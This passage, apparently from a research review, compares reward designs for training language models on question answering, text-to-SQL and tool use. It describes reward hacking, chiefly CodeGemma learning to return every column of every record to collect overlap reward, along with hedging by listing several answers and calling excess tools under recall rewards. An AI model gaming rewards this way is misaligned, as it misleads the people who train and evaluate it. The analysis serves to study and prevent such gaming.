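Part of this gain may come from hedging. A policy that lists two answers gets the same reward whether the question is ambiguous or the policy is uncertain. In the earlier example, with Paris at 60% and Lyon at 40%, listing both always earns 0.87, while naming only Paris earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 on average. Naming only Paris earns more on average only when its probability is above 85%, compared with 67% under plain F1, because the factor of 0.4 reduces the penalty for an extra wrong answer.

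The four benchmarks also have one gold answer per question, so a model that lists two answers scores 67% if one of them matches it. The 7B model could benefit from this because it gave 1.51 answers per question on average, while the comparison model gave only one. AmbigQA is a fairer test because people wrote its alternative answers, about two per question. The 7B model scored 48.1% on AmbigQA, against 44.6% for the model trained on single answers, so its advantage doesn't depend on benchmarks with only one gold answer.

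Like exact match, AnsF1 still rejects correct answers when an alias is missing. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, avoids this by having a judge decide which items match before it computes F1. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items, and the resulting F1 correlated at 0.965 with one based on human labels. That test covered ordinary answers, but using the same matching step in a reward would put a judge back into the training loop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the stronger models still rejected 15% to 28% of the new credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave.

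## Partial credit or pass/fail for SQL and tool-use tasks

A program can score a policy's database query by running it and the gold query and comparing the results, without judging the wording. Execution match makes this comparison pass/fail, while IoU and similar scores give partial credit. All of these methods score only the output, so they make some of the same errors.

### What execution match gets wrong

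A wrong query can pass if it happens to return the same result as the reference query on the test database. Running both queries on a second database with the same columns but different rows would usually expose the mistake.

Other errors come from the comparison. The usual form of execution match converts each result to a set, as Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DualSQL*. Spider uses this form, and so does BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large databases. A set has no order and no duplicates, so a query can pass even if it lacks a necessary ORDER BY or DISTINCT. A correct query can also fail because its columns are in a different order from the gold query's.

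Chen and colleagues wrote a replacement called *robust execution match* (REX), which is still pass/fail. It compares row order only if the gold query contains ORDER BY, counts duplicate rows, and looks for the arrangement of columns that gives the best match. The query passes only if that match is perfect.

They don't report how often either method disagrees with human verdicts, but they do score the same models with both. DualSQL is their trained system, and the two Qwen3 models are its untrained starting points. The table shows the percentage of queries that passed:

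| Model | BIRD, execution match | BIRD, REX | Spider, execution match | Spider, REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.6 | 52.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| DualSQL-4B | 68.0 | 64.0 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 56.6 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| DualSQL-8B | 71.1 | 68.6 | 83.1 | 80.8 |

These scores give only a minimum for how often the two methods disagree, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. On BIRD, at least 6.8% of Qwen3-4B's queries passed execution match but failed REX, which is 11% of those that passed execution match. On Spider, at least 3.4% of DualSQL-4B's queries failed execution match but passed REX, which is 19% of those that failed execution match.

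REX is wrong in some of its disagreements with execution match. It can accept a result with home and away goals swapped, and it can reject a valid row order when two rows tie.

A correct query also fails if the gold query is wrong, and no method of comparing results can fix that. While preparing their training data, Chen and colleagues found 466 BIRD questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, never solved in 32 attempts. They checked these questions by hand and corrected 384 annotation errors. Most of the questions were apparently just badly labelled.

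### Errors that leave the output unchanged

*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies query errors that don't affect the result. In one example, the question is "How many female students are enrolled?" The gold query counts rows in the student table, while the policy's query also joins tables it doesn't need. If the two counts are equal, both queries earn a reward of 1. The extra joins are slow, and they could give a wrong count on other data, for instance if a student appears twice in one of the joined tables.

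They measure how strongly a reward $R$ responds to a type of error $e$ by comparing two averages:

$$\text{RES}(R, e) = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{query contains } e] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{query doesn't contain } e]\,\Big|.$$

If Reward Error Sensitivity (RES) is 0, queries with the error get the same average reward as queries without it. If the baseline is the overall average reward, the average advantage is then 0 in both groups, and the update doesn't systematically make the error more or less likely. The error can still become rarer if it tends to occur with something that does affect the reward.

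In a single group, the update may reinforce the error. Suppose five rollouts answer the question about female students. One uses the clean query, one adds the needless joins but gets the right count, and three are wrong. GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1.22 each and the others −0.82, so the query with needless joins becomes more likely, and the update favors neither correct query over the other.

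The same is true of row IoU and every other overlap score that compares results, because two queries with the same output get the same score.

Their other example is a query with the right structure that filters on "Female" when the database stores "F". It scores 0, the same as a query that is wrong in every respect. Row IoU doesn't solve this problem when the query returns a count, because a wrong count gets no partial credit.

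RES is an absolute value, so it also does not show direction. A reward that is higher for queries with an error has a high RES, even though training with it would make the error more common.

The evidence in *Reward Blindness* comes from simulations and a reanalysis of published error counts. The simulated policy consists of only two probabilities, that of a filter error (initially 30%) and that of a join error (initially 20%). When no join error affects the output, training with execution match leaves the join-error rate at 20% after 2,000 steps, while filter errors fall to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors affect the output, the join-error rate falls to 5.4% after 500 steps. These results confirm the mathematics but are weak evidence about language models, in which one update can change many behaviors at once.

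Nair and colleagues reanalyzed error counts from four systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer BIRD questions. In the most accurate system, CHESS, an automatic detector flagged 5.1% of queries for needlessly complicated joins, and about 45% of those returned the right result. The detector therefore found join errors that left the result correct in at most 2.3% of all queries, and some of those were probably false alarms. None of the four systems was trained with reinforcement learning, so the counts can't show which errors remain after such training.

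Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they trained two 8B models that differed only in the reward, which was execution match for one and REX for the other.

| Training reward | BIRD, execution match | BIRD, REX |
|---|---|---|
| Execution match | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| REX | 69.6 | 66.7 |

The model trained with execution match had trouble with questions that need DISTINCT or ORDER BY, and execution match doesn't distinguish queries with these clauses from queries without them. Training with REX raised the stricter score by 3.0 points and the looser one by only 0.4. Errors in these clauses change the rows a query returns, so a better comparison of the rows was enough to correct them.

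If the rows are identical, the reward has to depend on the query itself. Nair and colleagues propose giving execution match at least half the weight and dividing the rest among automatic checks, such as whether each filter matches any rows. With these weights, a correct query never scores below an incorrect one, even if every check raises a false alarm. They haven't trained a language model with this reward, but in their simulation, the join-error rate after 500 steps fell to 2.1% with perfect checks and 3.3% with unreliable ones, compared with 5.4% for execution match alone. The checks that need only the database take about 30 milliseconds per query.

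### Scores for partly correct results

Row IoU gives no credit for a row with one wrong or extra value. In Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, the reward compares individual cells instead. It is the average of three scores:

- *Cell precision* is the share of the cells in the policy's result that also occur in the gold result.
- *Cell recall* is the share of the cells in the gold result that also occur in the policy's result.
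- *Tuple cardinality* compares only the number of rows. It is the smaller number divided by the larger.

The printed formulas for cell precision and cell recall have their denominators swapped, but the definitions in words and the main example agree with the versions above. The average makes up 85% of the total reward, and the rest is for correct formatting.

*SQL-ASTRA* (2026) compares whole columns. Its reward is 1 if the two results contain the same set of rows. If they don't, the program lists the distinct values in each column and counts how many gold columns have exactly the same values as some column in the policy's result. With $M$ matching columns, $N_G$ gold columns and $N_P$ columns in the policy's result, the reward is

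$$0.8 \times \frac{M^2}{N_G N_P} = 0.8 \times \frac{M}{N_G} \times \frac{M}{N_P}.$$

The two fractions on the right are the recall and precision of the columns. The factor of 0.8 keeps the reward below 1 when every column has the right values but the rows combine them wrongly.

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, use the Relaxed Exact Match Score (REMS), which they describe as the normalised overlap between the query's answer and the correct one, though they don't give a formula. A query that fails to run gets −100. One that runs gets 1 point, plus up to 100 for REMS and another 1,000 if the answer is completely right.

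To compare the scores, suppose a question asks for the names and cities of the employees in one department. The gold result has four rows:

| Name | City |
|---|---|
| Ana | Rome |
| Ben | Oslo |
| Cleo | Lima |
| Dan | Cairo |

The next table gives scores for seven imperfect results, all of which fail execution match. The scores assume that different employees have different names and cities, and they exclude formatting rewards and the adjustment for row order.

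| The policy's result | Row IoU | Average of cell scores | Column-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan's row is missing | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0 |
| The four correct rows and four others | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| An extra column with employee numbers | 0 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Names only | 0 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| City first, then name | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correct names, each with another employee's city | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Four employees from another department | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

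Row IoU gives credit for finding some of the rows, and the column-set score does the same for columns. In these examples, whenever one is above 0, the other is 0, so the choice between them should depend on which mistakes the policy makes most often. If it usually chooses the right columns but filters badly, the column-set score rarely gives partial credit.

The cell scores give some credit to results with either kind of mistake, but they are sometimes too generous. A result that assigns every employee to the wrong city gets full marks, because each of its cells occurs somewhere in the gold result. A result with its columns swapped, which many readers would accept, also gets full marks. REX would reject the first result and accept the second.

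The result in the last row of the table gets 0.33 just for having four rows. If a question asks for a count, any single number earns at least 0.33, however wrong it is. This works like a format floor, because it rewards the policy for returning a result of the right size but doesn't help it get closer to the right number.

### What the training comparisons found

Papicchio and colleagues and *SQL-ASTRA* both trained some models with pass/fail rewards and others with partial credit, keeping the other settings the same. Papicchio and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO on 9,007 BIRD questions, with 16 rollouts per question. They gave each model only the database tables it needed, which made the task easier. *SQL-ASTRA* used a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight rollouts per question. The table shows the percentage of BIRD development questions that each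 model answered correctly, measured by execution match.

| Partial credit | Training | Pass/fail reward | Partial-credit reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell scores | 3B | 48.5 | 50.0 | +1.5 |
| Cell scores | 7B | 55.2 | 56.1 | +0.9 |
| Cell scores | 3B, after fine-tuning | 48.2 | 48.2 | 0 |
| Cell scores | 7B, after fine-tuning | 51.6 | 53.7 | +2.1 |
| Column sets | 7B, single query | 58.5 | 59.4 | +0.9 |
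| Column sets | 7B, several queries | 61.1 | 62.5 | +1.4 |
| Column sets | 7B, several queries, reward for progress | 63.6 | 64.2 | +0.6 |

Partial credit did better in six of the seven comparisons and tied in the seventh, with an average lead of about one point. If neither kind of reward were better, all six non-zero differences would favour partial credit only one time in 64. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but they share models and test questions. Both research groups were also testing a reward they had proposed.

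The individual differences are small enough to be due to chance. Papicchio and colleagues used one training seed. They tested each model three times and report standard deviations below 0.01, or one percentage point, so the deviation could be as large as the gap at 7B. *SQL-ASTRA* tested caps other than 0.8. With a single query, caps of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gave scores of 59.2, 60.1 and 59.4. The paper calls this variation negligible, but it is as large as the gain from replacing pass/fail with partial credit.

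The results on harder questions don't show a clear pattern either. On the 143 development questions that BIRD labels as challenging, cell scores raised the 3B model's accuracy from 27.3% to 33.6%, a gain of nine questions. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 38.5%, a loss of three questions.

Most of the improvement Papicchio and colleagues report came from reinforcement learning with either reward, though they call partial credit "crucial" for guiding models. The untrained 3B model scored 38.2%. Training with pass/fail added 10.3 points, and using partial credit instead added another 1.5. At 7B, pass/fail added 7.6 points and partial credit another 0.9.

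One reason for the small effect may be that these models already solved many of the questions. Before training, the model in *SQL-ASTRA* answered 47.5% of BIRD questions correctly, so many groups of eight would contain both right and wrong results, and pass/fail already gives a signal in those groups. In the small search agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained, fewer than 5% of early rollouts were correct, so partial credit could help in far more groups. In *SQL-ASTRA*, column-set matching gave partial credit to 13.7% of the base model's results, apparently as a share of all questions.

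Changes to the interaction had a larger effect than partial credit. With a pass/fail reward, letting the model run several queries raised its score from 58.5 to 61.1. A reward for progress, which scores each query in a rollout and adds up the changes, added another 2.5 points. It penalizes a fall in a query's score 1.5 times as heavily as it rewards an equal rise, so a policy can't gain reward by repeatedly breaking and fixing its query. When rises and falls were weighted equally, the model repeated itself, and its score dropped from 64.2 to 60.1.

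The results were less clear on other benchmarks. With a single query, the column-set score raised accuracy on Spider from 79.2% to 79.3% and made no difference on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, which has harder tasks from business databases. With several queries, accuracy on those 135 questions rose from 5.9% to 8.1%, or from 8 correct answers to 11.

Neither these experiments nor the IPR and RRO experiments train one model on row IoU and another on execution match. The results for cells and columns are only indirect evidence about IoU, because IoU gives partial credit to answers with different mistakes.

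### The case for pass/fail

Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a family of models from 2025, learned from a pass/fail reward. According to Nair and colleagues, its developers avoided extra reward terms because of training instability.

Chen and colleagues list BIRD scores of 68.9% for the 7B model, 70.1% for the 14B model and 70.5% for the 32B model. Reasoning-SQL scored 64.0% at 7B and 65.3% at 14B. Its reward combined execution match, a score from a model judge, and partial credit for choosing the right tables and columns, sharing short sequences of words with the gold query, and writing valid SQL.

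This comparison isn't a fair test of the rewards because the 7B models had different starting points. According to *SQL-ASTRA*, Arctic started from OmniSQL-7B, which scored 64.1% on BIRD, while Reasoning-SQL started from a model that scored 58.2%. By these figures, Arctic gained 4.8 points and Reasoning-SQL gained 5.8. Arctic also trained on more datasets. Its results show that pass/fail rewards can produce a strong model, but they don't show that partial credit would have made it worse.

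*SQL-ASTRA* includes a closer comparison, in which both models start from OmniSQL-7B. Training with pass/fail and a single query gave 67.4%, about the same as the 67.6% the paper lists for Arctic. Allowing several queries and adding column-set matching and the reward for progress gave 69.1%. The second model combined all three changes, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.7-point gain came from partial credit.

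Pass/fail also prevents a policy from earning reward by returning too much, an advantage that doesn't show up in average scores. Kulkarni and Srikumar saw this problem when they trained CodeGemma-7B on questions about athletes' medals. For a question about the city where a badminton player had won the most medals, CodeGemma returned every column of every medal record for that player. This earned 101 points, 1 for a query that ran and 100 for overlap. The policy learned to reuse the query for other questions by changing only the athlete's name.

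Such a large result earned the full 100 points for overlap, so REMS must work much like recall. Row IoU would have given it 0, because no row with extra columns matches the gold row. Column-set matching would also have given it 0, because the city column contained other cities too. The average of the cell scores would have been a little over 1/3, since recall alone contributes 1/3.

Because Kulkarni and Srikumar sampled only two queries per question, the 1,000-point bonus for the correct city mattered to a query that returned everything only when the other query was correct. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better query an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap. When CodeGemma's other query ran but had no overlap with the answer, a query that returned everything got the same advantage as a correct one would have.

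A large bonus works better in larger groups. Suppose eight rollouts include one correct answer that earns 1,101 points, one that returns everything and earns 101, and six wrong answers that earn 1 each. The average is 151, so returning everything scores below average and the update makes it less likely. If none of the eight is correct, returning everything is again the best result in the group, however large the bonus is.

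CodeGemma's exact-match score barely changed during training, from 49.48% to 49.65%, although the share of its queries that failed to run fell from 11.1% to 4.5%. With the same partial-credit reward, SQLCoder-7B's score rose from 31.49% to 49.83%. Kulkarni and Srikumar didn't train either model with a pass/fail reward, so their results don't show how much the partial credit contributed.

Choosing training questions carefully can reduce the need for partial credit. Before training DualSQL, Chen and colleagues removed 2,715 BIRD questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in all 16 attempts and the 466 that Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved. Both kinds tend to produce groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. After adding back the questions with corrected annotations, they had 3,755 questions.

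DualSQL's reward for SQL is 1 for a result that passes REX and 0 for one that fails, with a bonus of 0.1 if a correct rollout used a tool. It also has a format floor of 0.1 and a penalty for very long rollouts. DualSQL's 8B model scored 71.1% on BIRD, slightly more than the 32B Arctic model, but it also had tools for inspecting the database and a separate step for choosing tables and columns, so the reward is only one possible reason for its success. The REX program calculates a fractional similarity before checking whether it equals 1. Using that fraction as the reward would have tested partial credit directly, but Chen and colleagues didn't report such a run.

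### Rewarding the right tool calls

Rewards can also give partial credit for an agent's actions. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer chemistry questions by calling tools such as property calculators and databases. Each question has a gold sequence of two to six calls, averaging 3.15. Two of their rewards are the recall and F1 of the tool names.

Rewarding recall alone encourages the agent to call as many tools as possible. Suppose the gold sequence uses three tools. An agent that calls these three and 13 others has a recall of 1, while an agent that calls only two of the three has a recall of 0.67. Under F1, the first agent scores 6/19, or 0.32, and the second scores 4/5, or 0.8.

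The agents could make one call per turn for up to 16 turns. If an agent used every turn to call a different tool and always included the gold ones, its recall would be perfect, but its F1 over the whole test set would be only about 0.33. It would also never give an answer, which a reward based only on tool names doesn't penalize. Dariani and colleagues report that their reward designs caused problems including excessive tool calls and failure to finish. They introduced the F1 versions to discourage extra calls, and they also tried rewards that weight the tools and the answer equally.

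Favouring recall doesn't always lead a model to select everything. When DualSQL chooses tables and columns for a question, it earns a reward of 1 for an exact match and up to 0.9 for any other selection that includes everything necessary. Suppose a database has 100 tables and columns, and a question needs five of them. Selecting all 100 earns 0.75, while selecting all the right tables but missing one column earns at most 0.7. Even so, the trained 8B model had a precision of 93.1% and a recall of 90.0%. The extra reward for an exact match may have been enough to stop it from selecting everything.

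The trained chemistry agents also called tools accurately. The table compares their results with the best published results from CheMatAgent, an earlier system that searches many possible sequences of tool calls. Both systems answered the same 200 test questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Starting model | System | Tool F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CheMatAgent | 90.80 | 67.32% |
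| Qwen-2.5-7B | Dariani and colleagues | 95.76 | 68.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CheMatAgent | 92.47 | 72.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dariani and colleagues | 95.93 | 64.00% |

With Llama, the agent with the higher tool F1 gave fewer correct answers. Its tool choices matched the gold sequence more closely, but a correct answer also required filling in the tools' inputs correctly and reporting the right values.
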